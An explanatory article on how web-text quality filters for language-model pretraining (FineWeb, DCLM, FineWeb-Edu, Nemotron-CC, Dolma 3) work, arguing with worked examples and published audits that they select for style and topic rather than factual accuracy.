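# What quality filters for language-model training data select, and how that differs from truth

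## How web text is filtered before a model is trained on it

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Most of that corpus comes from the public web, but developers leave most of the web out. They remove pages in the wrong language, pages that are mostly menus and adverts, and copies of pages they already have. Then they usually run a quality classifier, a small model that scores each remaining document, and drop those below a chosen threshold.

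Published quality classifiers respond to how a text reads, what it is about and how closely it resembles texts that developers have picked out as good. None of the widely used ones checks whether a text is true. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which runs six of these classifiers on web pages, defines quality as "a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining". That prediction is in turn a stand-in for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for models. Whether accurate text tends to score well anyway, and what happens to text that is well written but wrong, depends on how the filters work.

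Almost everything outsiders know about this comes from open corpora, whose makers publish their methods. Commercial developers often treat theirs as trade secrets.

### From crawl to clean text

Suppose a page on a hiking website explains why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. A model can be trained on that page only if a crawler fetches it first. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine corpora built directly on Common Crawl and notes that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

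The archive holds the page as raw HTML, with its navigation bar, cookie notice and links to other articles. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much menu text and boilerplate, so they extracted the text from the HTML themselves. Their corpus, FineWeb, comes from the company Hugging Face and contains 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, measured the effect of the extraction tool with a testbed, DCLM, that holds the training recipe fixed and varies only the data. Their small models averaged 24.1 or 24.5 over 22 tasks with the two better extraction tools and 20.7 with Common Crawl's plain text, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

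Next, a language identifier estimates the page's language. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses the same cut-off. Its text extraction, blocklist of web addresses and language filter together left 48% of the original documents.

Rule-based filters come next. They are deliberately crude and work by counting simple features of the text. One rule drops pages containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy text designers use, and another drops pages with a curly bracket, a sign of stray computer code. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, looked for those on which the two versions differed, and tested sixteen candidate rules by training models. They kept three, which remove pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, pages with too much text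 in repeated lines, and pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they cut about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The hiking page easily passes these filters if its author used full stops.

The next step removes copies. FineWeb's program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. For two pages that share a proportion *s* of their five-word runs, the chance of such a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% when *s* is 0.75 and 98.8% when *s* is 0.85. The program keeps one page, chosen at random, from each cluster of copies.

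Removing duplicate pages can affect the quality of the text that remains. When Penedo and colleagues removed copies across all their crawls at once, only a tenth of one 2013 crawl was left, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than a model trained on what they had removed. The remaining text had more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. This may be because people copy pages they find useful, while junk is often unique. FineWeb therefore removes copies only within each crawl.

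*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, gives document counts for the whole filtering sequence. The model's web corpus, part of a collection called Dolma 3, began with 104 crawls.

| Stage in Dolma 3 | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After address blocklist, rules and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
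| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampled into the final training mix, by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the model. The quality classifier runs last and removes far fewer documents than the earlier steps, which need less compute. But those steps mostly remove junk and repetition, while the classifier selects from pages that already look like ordinary prose.

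### Classifiers that learn from a reference set

Perplexity filtering, an early method that some corpora still use, scores prose by how predictable it is. *CCNet* (2019) describes a pipeline that uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia to measure each page's perplexity, or how badly the model predicts the page's words. Low perplexity means that the page reads like Wikipedia. The pipeline then sorts the pages of each language by perplexity into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail.

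A classifier goes about it differently, by learning from two piles of text. One is the reference set, the texts it should treat as good; the other is ordinary web text. It learns to tell the piles apart, and its score for a new page is its estimate that the page belongs in the first. (In the ideal case, the score rises with the ratio between how likely the page is in the first pile and how likely it is in the second.)

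OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, made the method well known. Its reference set combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, which Penedo and colleagues describe as the non-Wikipedia pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of users' votes. Part of the standard of quality was therefore, indirectly, that a few Reddit users had liked a link. The classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, trained to distinguish the reference set from unfiltered Common Crawl.

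GPT-3's developers kept some low-scoring documents instead of applying a hard threshold, because they wanted to include a little text unlike the reference set. They kept a document if a random draw from a Pareto distribution, with its parameter set to 9, exceeded one minus the document's score. A document with a score *s* between 0 and 1 therefore had a (2 − *s*)⁻⁹ probability of being kept. That probability is 100% at a score of 1, 42% at 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and about one in 500 at 0. Filtering and removing duplicates together reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

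Later filters used the same method with a different reference set. For DCLM, Li and colleagues trained a classifier with fastText, a program that classifies documents by their words and short word sequences and is fast enough to run on the whole web. They used about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half a random sample of web text that had already passed rule-based filters. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes this mixture as instruction and question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose. The filter keeps the 10% of documents that the classifier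 scores highest.

Li and colleagues arrived at this recipe by trying alternatives. With the same classifier and the same 10% cut, models with 7 billion parameters scored as follows on the 22-task average:

| Reference set | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Mix resembling GPT-3's | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages shared on Reddit) | 34.7 |

Wikipedia, which has the strictest sourcing rules of the four, came third, while the set of chatbot exercises and popular forum answers came first. Nobody measured accuracy in this comparison, so the result isn't evidence that the winning set is less accurate, but it does mean that the set wasn't chosen for accuracy. In a separate comparison with smaller models, Li and colleagues found that perplexity filtering scored 29.0, close to the fastText classifier's 30.2.

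*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) calls this family of methods classifier-based quality filtering and reports its use in the pipelines of GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA, Google's PaLM and DCLM.

### Classifiers that copy a teacher model

The second design uses written criteria instead of a reference set. A large language model, called the teacher model, scores a sample of pages against the criteria. A small model, called a rubric classifier, learns to reproduce those scores and then scores the remaining pages.

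FineWeb-Edu, the best-known example, is a subset of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a small regression model on 410,000 of those scores and held back 50,000 to test it. When the task was to separate pages scoring at least 3 from the rest, the small model reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 82%. The test used Llama 3's scores as the correct answers, so the result measures how well the small model matches Llama 3, not how well Llama 3 scored the pages.

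Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 processors, and the threshold of 3 cut it from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks against performance on the others. A version with a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), the report on another open corpus.

The rubric awards a page up to five points, one at a time. A page earns the first for basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains adverts. It can earn the second even if the material is disorganised and has an "incoherent writing style". The third requires coherent text that is appropriate for educational use and relevant to school curricula. The fourth requires "a clear and consistent writing style" and little irrelevant material, and the fifth requires detailed reasoning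 in a style that is "easy to follow". The rubric also focuses on grade-school level, because the teacher model might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

The rubric has no criterion for whether the content is correct or cites sources. A capable teacher model may still mark down an error it notices, since a page that teaches false physics is arguably not "appropriate for educational use", but its instructions don't include checking for errors. The small classifier that does the actual filtering learns from the teacher's scores, so it can learn to penalize errors only to the extent that these deductions affect the scores.

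Other developers have made accuracy an explicit criterion. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to find defects in sample text, and it lists "Accurate", defined as "Factually sound and logically complete", separately from "Informative". But the model's only two tools are for reading and writing a list of known defects. It can't look anything up, so it can only judge what is factually sound from its own training.

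Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chip maker NVIDIA, combines the two designs. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) worried that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters each recognised only about 10% of the good text, and that both discarded around 90% of the data. They trained two new rubric classifiers on FineWeb-Edu's sample pages, using scores from Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B, and added the DCLM classifier as a third. Each classifier ranks all the documents and divides them into 20 buckets, each holding about 5% of the documents. A document's final score is the highest of its three, so a high rank from one classifier is enough.

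Su and colleagues tested each bucket by continuing the training of a partly trained model, with about a third of the data drawn from that bucket, and measuring the effect on nine tasks. They used the results to merge the 20 buckets into five levels, from low to high. They also exempted high-scoring text from the rule-based and perplexity filters, because those filters had been removing 18% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly.

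A language model rewrote the lowest-scoring documents in the style of Wikipedia, which yielded 336 billion tokens of new training text. Su and colleagues say that this reduces errors, but they also stress that the model is used only to change the style of the given text, not as a source of knowledge. A false claim on a badly written page could presumably remain in the rewritten version, now in encyclopedic prose.

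### What recent corpora use

Both designs are in use today, often together. Dolma 3 scores web pages with a fastText classifier like DCLM's. The classifier's reference set contains OpenHermes and ELI5, plus two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. For mathematics and code, Dolma 3 includes FineMath and Stack-Edu, which were already filtered by classifiers for educational value.

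Dolma 3 also uses the quality score in a new way, to set how often a page appears in the training data as well as whether it appears at all. *Olmo 3* sorts the web pages into 24 topics, divides each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, and repeats the best tiers. In one of the paper's examples, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times.

Elsewhere the picture is much the same:

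- *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an open model whose training data includes FineWeb-Edu at the usual threshold of 3.
- GneissWeb uses two fastText classifiers, DCLM's and one trained partly on a language model's educational ratings.
- *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) applies a fastText quality classifier and an educational one to Arabic.
- *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) carries FineWeb-Edu's scale over to Romanian.
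- *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) opts for fastText, mainly because it costs so much less to run.

The designs differ in whether their standard for good text comes from a set of examples or from a language model's scores. GneissWeb's second classifier suggests that the difference is not in the software, and *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* likewise uses a fastText imitation of the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

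*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes what developers want from this last step. After the rules have run, a lot of clean but shallow text remains, such as generic or promotional copy, and developers use the classifier to separate it from informative writing. That aim is sensible, but it differs from removing falsehoods, because false text can also read as informative.

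### Four versions of one passage

Suppose that the hiking page contains a short passage on boiling water, and that four versions of it exist.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | At high altitude, air pressure is lower, and water therefore boils at a lower temperature: about 90 °C at 3,000 metres. Cooking times are consequently longer. | At high altitude, air pressure is lower, and water therefore boils at a higher temperature: about 110 °C at 3,000 metres. Cooking times are consequently shorter. |
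| **Informal** | ok so up in the mountains theres less air pressure and water boils at a lower temp, like 90 C at 3000 m. everything cooks slower lol | ok so up in the mountains theres less air pressure and water boils at a higher temp, like 110 C at 3000 m. everything cooks faster lol |

The rows differ in style, meaning the passage's fluency, formality, layout and register. The columns differ in factual accuracy, the share of checkable claims that are true. Each version makes four such claims, about air pressure, the boiling point, the figure at 3,000 metres and cooking time. All four are true in the left column, but only the claim about air pressure is true in the right column.

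Fact density, the number of checkable claims whether or not they are true, is the same in all four cells. It is easy to confuse with accuracy because both sound like "being informative". Adding a sentence such as "Many hikers take a keen interest in the subject of mountain cooking" to the formal versions would make them longer but add almost nothing checkable. The false version contains as many checkable claims as the true one, including a number and a causal explanation, so there is no obvious reason why a filter that rewards informative text would score them differently.

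The two texts in each column differ in most of their wording, and in capitals and punctuation, all of which rules and word-based classifiers can detect. The two texts in each row differ by only three words, which are equally ordinary in both. A fastText classifier uses only words and short sequences, so it has very little basis for telling them apart. A teacher model has a better chance because it may know the physics, but FineWeb-Edu's rubric includes no instruction to deduct points for physics errors.

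Removing copies can also discard one of the two formal versions. If they appear in otherwise identical pages of a thousand words, the pages share about 97% of their five-word runs. FineWeb's program would almost certainly treat the pages as copies and keep one at random. Dolma 3's would keep the one the crawler had fetched more recently.

A filter that selects for style because truth is hard to measure is using style as a proxy for truth. How good the proxy is depends on how much web text falls into each of four groups: formal and right, formal and wrong, sloppy and right, and sloppy and wrong. If nearly all formal explanations were right and nearly all sloppy ones wrong, a filter for style would also filter fairly well for truth.

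Source reliability is a rating of a website's record of accuracy, and it applies to everything the site publishes. All four versions would get the same rating if they appeared on the same hiking site, and the true one would get a worse rating on a site known for hoaxes. Neither FineWeb nor Dolma 3 describes any such rating among its filters. Both do block some web addresses, FineWeb to remove adult content and Dolma 3 to remove adult content and spam.

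## What a quality score can and cannot measure

The two formal passages on boiling water differ by three words, and one of them is false. Whether a quality score could tell them apart depends on what the score estimates. For classifiers trained on a reference set, probability theory gives an exact answer in the ideal case.

### What an ideal classifier computes

For a document *x*, p_HQ(x) is the probability of drawing *x* from the reference set, and p_LQ(x) is the probability of drawing it from ordinary web text. HQ and LQ stand for "high quality" and "low quality", but the training labels record only which of the two sources each document came from.

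Suppose the classifier trains on equally many documents from the two piles. Before anyone reads *x*, each pile then has a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* came from the reference set is ½ p_HQ(x) divided by the sum of ½ p_HQ(x) and ½ p_LQ(x). The halves cancel, which leaves the ideal score:

*s*(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Nait Saada and colleagues base their analysis of quality filters on this formula. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_LQ(x) gives *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x). Because *s* increases with *r*, ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by this ratio. A document four times as likely in the reference set as on the web scores 0.8, and one equally likely in both scores 0.5.

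If the piles contain γ web documents for every reference document, the ratio is γ*s*/(1 − *s*). This imbalance changes the scores but not their order, so a filter that keeps the top 10% keeps the same documents. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) warns that real classifiers are typically poorly calibrated, so it is safer to read a score as a rank than as a probability.

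The ratio is older than these filters. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, trace many methods for selecting text on a given subject to a 2010 technique called Moore-Lewis selection. It trains one language model on the wanted kind of text and another on general text, then ranks documents by the difference between the log-probabilities the two models assign them, which is the logarithm of the same ratio.

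A document can score well because text like it is rare on the ordinary web, not only because it is typical of the reference set. Any difference between the reference set and the web documents can affect the score, including differences nobody meant to select for. When Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as the reference set, the classifier gave higher scores to shorter texts because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than web pages. Choosing OpenOrca texts of a different length didn't remove the bias, which went away only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web documents.

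The formula has no term for truth, but truth can affect the score through the two probabilities. Even an ideal score favors true pages only to the extent that the reference set is more accurate than the web on the point in question. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the reference set has 99 pages with the correct boiling point for every page with the wrong one, and that the web has only nine. For two otherwise identical pages, the ratio *r* is then 11 times higher for the true one, and an ideal classifier would rank it far above the false one. If the mistake were equally common in both, the two pages would score the same, and if it were more common in the reference set, the false page would score higher.

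It would also need to know the probability of a whole document, down to the last word. Practical classifiers estimate something much coarser.

### Why one wrong fact barely moves the score

fastText, the program behind DCLM's filter, has a very simple design, which Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe. It looks up a list of numbers for each word and each short word sequence, averages the lists, and feeds the average to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

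Consider a page of 1,000 words and a classifier that uses single words and adjacent pairs, a common setting. The page has 1,000 single words and 999 pairs. Changing one date or name replaces one single word and two pairs, or three features out of 1,999. The three changed words in the boiling-water passage replace nine features, less than half a percent of what goes into the average. (An unusual word with an extreme weight could matter more, especially on a very short page.)

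The fixed weights are a deeper problem than the averaging. The word "higher" adds the same amount to the score in the false claim that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains as in the true claim that it boils at a higher temperature in a pressure cooker. The pair "higher temperature" also adds the same amount in both. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that using only single words changed a fastText classifier's score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is therefore close to a tally of vocabulary, and almost any false claim can be written in words that score well.

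FineWeb-Edu's classifier works from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole text so that similar texts get similar lists. Unlike a tally of words, an embedding can reflect word order and context. But Penedo and colleagues froze a general-purpose embedding model and trained only a linear regression on top, so the regression can use a difference between two pages only if their embeddings already reflect it.

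General-purpose embeddings often capture very little of that difference. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) compared 8,327 short texts with two variants each. One was a near-copy with one fact changed, such as magnesium to beryllium, and the other was a rewrite in another style meant to keep every fact. Cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, averaged 0.9919 for the false near-copy and 0.8269 for the faithful rewrite. The false near-copy was closer to the original in 99.58% of cases.

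For embeddings scaled to length 1, the distance between two texts with similarity *c* is √(2(1 − *c*)), which is about 0.13 for the changed fact and 0.59 for the changed style. A linear score can change by at most a fixed multiple of this distance, so its maximum change is more than four times as large for the style as for the fact. The actual change could in principle still be larger for the fact if the regression put nearly all its weight on the small part of the embedding that changes with the fact, but FineWeb-Edu's regression isn't specifically trained to do that.

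Adeola tested only one small embedding model, and not the one FineWeb-Edu uses. A language model wrote the variants, and no human checked them. The faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which accounts for part of the gap. But the false copy still came out well ahead where the rewrites were shortest. Even after Adeola trained the model to put the faithful rewrite closer, it did so in only 29% of cases.

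Embedding models also have trouble distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small encoder models, the family FineWeb-Edu draws on, averaged 51%. On four-digit whole numbers, the average was exactly 50%. The models may do as poorly on years, which also have four digits, but the test left out dates.

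### A filter for formal text, on 1,000 documents

A filter that can't see a wrong fact may still raise the accuracy of a corpus, if wrong facts tend to turn up in text it drops for other reasons. Imagine 1,000 documents, of which 750 are true and 250 false, and a filter that keeps the formal ones. (Real documents mix true and false claims, but treating each as one or the other keeps the arithmetic short.)

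| | Formal, true | Formal, false | Informal, true | Informal, false | Share of kept documents that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Style is unrelated to truth | 300 | 100 | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| **B.** Formal text is more often true | 360 | 40 | 390 | 210 | 90% |
| **C.** As B, after rewriting | 360 | 140 | 390 | 110 | 72% |

In A, the filter keeps 400 documents and accuracy stays at 75%. In B, it also keeps 400, but 360 of them are true, so accuracy rises to 90%. However, the filter in B also drops 390 true documents, more than half of all the true ones, because they are informal.

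Scenario C is the same as scenario B, except that someone has rewritten 100 of the false informal documents in formal prose without changing what they claim. The filter now keeps 500 documents, of which 360 (72%) are true. The 500 it discards are 78% true, so filtering gives a worse result than keeping all 1,000 documents, which are 75% true.

A stylistic proxy raises accuracy only if true documents survive filtering at a higher rate than false ones. Filtering multiplies the odds that a document is true by the survival rate of true documents divided by that of false ones. The odds start at 750 to 250, or 3. In B, 48% of true documents and 16% of false ones survive, so the odds triple to 9, meaning 90% of the kept documents are true. In C, the survival rate of false documents rises to 56%, and the odds fall to about 2.6, below where they started. Here, 80 rewritten documents, 8% of the collection,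 are enough to eliminate the gain.

The effect of rewriting depends on whose documents are rewritten. If half of the informal documents in B, true and false alike, became formal, the filter would keep 700 documents, and 79% of them would be true. Improving everyone's prose equally weakens the proxy but never pushes the share of true documents below the 75% baseline. The share falls below the baseline only if the prose of false documents improves more than that of true ones.

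### Why style and truth go together, and why they come apart

It is reasonable to guess that much of the older web resembles B. Albalak and colleagues use "high-quality" for text that people wrote and probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles. People who take the time to edit their sentences often check their facts too. A magazine that employs a copy editor may also employ a fact-checker, while a page written quickly to attract clicks probably had neither.

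Style also takes little computation to measure. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) estimates that looking up evidence can add hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. At one second per claim and ten claims per page, checking the 9.7 billion pages left in Dolma 3 before its final sampling would take about 3,000 years of computing time, which could be split across machines. A developer who can't devote that much computing time to checking claims, and who believes that the web looks like B, has good reason to filter for style.

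Albalak and colleagues' definition concerns how a text was produced, but a classifier's only input is the finished text. Wikipedia is fairly reliable because editors argue over it and ask for sources. A classifier trained on Wikipedia learns the wording that results from this process, but anyone can write that way without it.

Editing also misses some factual errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) classifies errors reported in published corrections, including wrong names, dates, digits and units, and words replaced by their opposites. One-word errors like these hardly change a quality score. In one Japanese example, the text puts the 1994 football World Cup in Brazil instead of the United States.

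Some writers also have a reason to style inaccurate pages to score well, because text in a training corpus can influence a model's later answers about a product or a politician. The makers of open corpora publish their filtering criteria, so these writers can learn what to imitate. Writers with accurate pages have the same incentive, but many have never heard of these filters, so restyling could weaken the correlation between score and accuracy. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that a Wikipedia-style rewrite would reverse FineWeb-Edu's decision on about 7% of documents.

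The correlation can fail even when nobody is writing with a filter in mind, because language models let people produce formal prose with very little effort. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) call precise writing "a (very imperfect) proxy for the care" behind a team's work. They looked for signs of language-model use in the abstracts of preprints from three repositories, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among preprints without such signs, but with a lower chance among preprints that had them. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

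The study measures publication, not truth, and complexity, which is not quite the same as formality. It is also observational, it misses authors who heavily edited the model's output, and its data end in June 2024. Still, it is the clearest example so far of a stylistic feature whose correlation with quality reversed once the feature became easy to produce.

A filter can't fix this by treating machine-assisted prose as bad. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that such assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. When every text comes from a language model, surface qualities may carry no information about correctness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all the models' answers were highly on-topic, but the correlation between an answer's relevance and its correctness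 was only 0.08, which is close to situation A.

The usual evaluations of quality classifiers don't test whether accurate web pages are more likely to pass the filter than inaccurate ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares classifiers by their agreement with quality judgements and by how efficiently models train on the text each classifier favours. A direct test would sample pages at random from just before the filter, have people check the claims against outside sources without seeing the scores, and compare how often accurate and inaccurate pages pass. The comparison should hold topic constant, because a filter that favours science over celebrity gossip might raise accuracy even if style were unrelated to accuracy. It should also cover crawls from before and after language models became common, since the correlation between style and accuracy may have changed.

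Such a test can be small. In B, 90% of the kept documents are true, compared with 65% of the dropped ones. By the usual statistical conventions, about 45 documents from each group would probably be enough to detect a gap that wide. Detecting smaller gaps, or getting separate results by topic, would take many more, and most of the work would be checking the claims.

### What a teacher model can judge and a small model can copy

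A rubric classifier has no reference set, so the ratio formula doesn't apply. A false claim can pass the filter if the teacher model fails to detect it or if the small classifier fails to reproduce the teacher's score.

A teacher that can't look anything up has to estimate how likely a claim is to be true from stored knowledge alone, which Vazhentsev and colleagues call fact-checking without retrieval. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) finds that models can tell whether many claims are true this way.

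Obscure facts are harder for a teacher model to check. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models answer poorly when the relevant information appeared only a few times in their training data. A teacher may well miss a wrong founding date for a village school. Stronger models will have learned more of these facts, but no model can have learned in training about events that happened after its training data ended.

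A teacher model may also grade style, even when it is instructed to grade substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models as graders of medical text, reports that they may reward fluency despite factual errors and mistake an assertive tone for professional credibility. It adds that a grader may overlook errors that models in its own family tend to make. This could matter for filtering as models from the same few families write more of the web.

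*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English models, includes accuracy in its quality rubric. Llama 3.1 70B gave each of 500,000 documents a single label of low, medium or high quality, based on six criteria: "Content Accuracy" (factual reliability and the use of credible sources), clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. Because one label covers all six, a false page that does well on the other five may still be rated high.

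The small classifier then learned to predict the teacher's labels. It matched them on about 81% of 10,000 test documents. Of the 1,462 documents the teacher had labeled low, the classifier rated 77, or about 5%, as high. On the full corpus, it scored each document from only its first 512 tokens, so an error later in the document could not affect the score.

Copying a teacher's scores loses the most information about errors that barely show in the embeddings. Suppose a teacher gives true pages of a certain kind a 4 and false ones a 2, and their embeddings are practically identical. An ordinary regression then does best by predicting the average score for both. If 90% of these pages are true, both get 3.8. FineWeb-Edu rounds scores to whole numbers before applying its threshold of 3, so it would keep both. If only 20% are true, both get 2.4, which rounds to 2, and it would remove both. The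 teacher's fact-checking then affects whole kinds of page instead of single pages. The filter can therefore remove an accurate page on a subject full of quack cures and keep a false page from a usually reliable genre.

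## Audits of what the filters keep and drop

To audit a quality filter, researchers run it on texts whose topic, dialect or publisher's record of accuracy, for example, is known, and compare the scores. An audit can reveal only preferences related to the properties they test. Researchers have mostly tested topic, format and language, because a program can label those on millions of pages, whereas labeling the same pages for accuracy would take fact-checkers.

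### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's published description. Their reference set had about 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText. For contrast, they used 240 million words from a 2019 crawl. The rebuilt classifier is a logistic regression, like the original, and uses single words and pairs of adjacent words as features. It classified 91.7% of the test material correctly.

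They wanted to know whose writing the filter would keep. Comparing news sites with forums would mix the effect of the author with the effect of the genre, so they used American high school newspapers, a single genre with many kinds of author. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019, and used each school's ZIP code to look up census data about its neighborhood.

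School articles scored lower than ordinary news, as expected with a reference set full of professional journalism. The differences among the school articles are more informative. Gururangan and colleagues ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Feature of the opinion piece | Effect on score |
|---|---|
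| About Trump and the presidential election, instead of food | +35 |
| About sports, instead of food | +25 |
| About music, instead of food | +11 |
| About Christmas and holidays, instead of food | −6 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Contains "I", "you" or another first- or second-person pronoun | −5 |

Differences of this size greatly change a document's chance of being kept under GPT-3's sampling rule. A document that scores 50 has a 2.6% chance, and one that scores 85 has a 28% chance. Changing the topic from restaurants to the election could therefore make a student's column that scored 50 about eleven times as likely to be kept, even if nothing else about the writing changed.

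The reference set helps explain this. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, with the most coming from the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. A column on the election shares more vocabulary with their journalism than a column on the school cafeteria does.

The effects of neighborhood are smaller. Across 968 schools, a school's average score rose by one point with 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas, 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree, home values twice as high, or four times as many students. These effects add up, so the regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of nearby adults have degrees and one in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

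That regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and the effect of home values is no longer significant once the schools' racial makeup or the county's voting record is added. The regression also doesn't control for topic or length. Students in wealthy cities may write longer articles, or more articles about national politics, and either would raise their scores. The filter would keep their work more often whatever the cause, but it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the way they write.

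### News outlets, exam essays and prize-winning books

In the same study, Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with the reliability of news sources. They used ratings of popular news outlets from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that reviews publishers, and ran the filter on about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored high.

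The p-value came from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the shares of the two groups that fall below each possible threshold and takes the largest gap. With samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 percentage points, so the two groups' survival rates would have differed by less than two points wherever a developer had set the threshold. That difference is negligible for a filter that keeps half of all articles, but it matters more for one that keeps a tenth, where it could mean keeping 11% of one group and 9% of the other.

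This is fairly good evidence that GPT-3's filter does not thin out unreliable news sites. It is weaker evidence about individual articles, because unreliable outlets also publish accurate weather reports and football scores, and reliable ones make mistakes.

How much weaker depends on how much the outlets differ in accuracy. Suppose an article's chance of survival depends only on whether it is accurate. The gap in survival rates between the two groups of outlets is then the difference in their shares of accurate articles multiplied by the difference between the survival rates of accurate and inaccurate articles. If 95% of articles from the reliable outlets are accurate and 70% from the unreliable ones, a gap of 1.9 points means survival rates for accurate and inaccurate articles differ by at most 7.6 points. If the shares are 95% and 85%, they could differ by 19 points. The null result therefore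 rules out a strong preference for accurate articles only if a large share of the unreliable outlets' articles are inaccurate.

The comparison also doesn't control for topic, which could hide a preference. If the unreliable outlets wrote more about elections, higher scores for political vocabulary might have cancelled out a penalty for something else. Articles from one outlet also tend to resemble each other, so the 17,600 articles provide less information about outlets in general than 17,600 unrelated articles would.

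Researchers use ratings of outlets because rating individual articles takes so much work. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) considers article ratings preferable, but notes how hard it is to rate tens of thousands of articles by hand. It instead uses a score that combines six sets of expert ratings of websites. The six sets largely agreed, which gives some confidence in the ratings of outlets, but the combined score reflects judgments of bias as well as factual accuracy.

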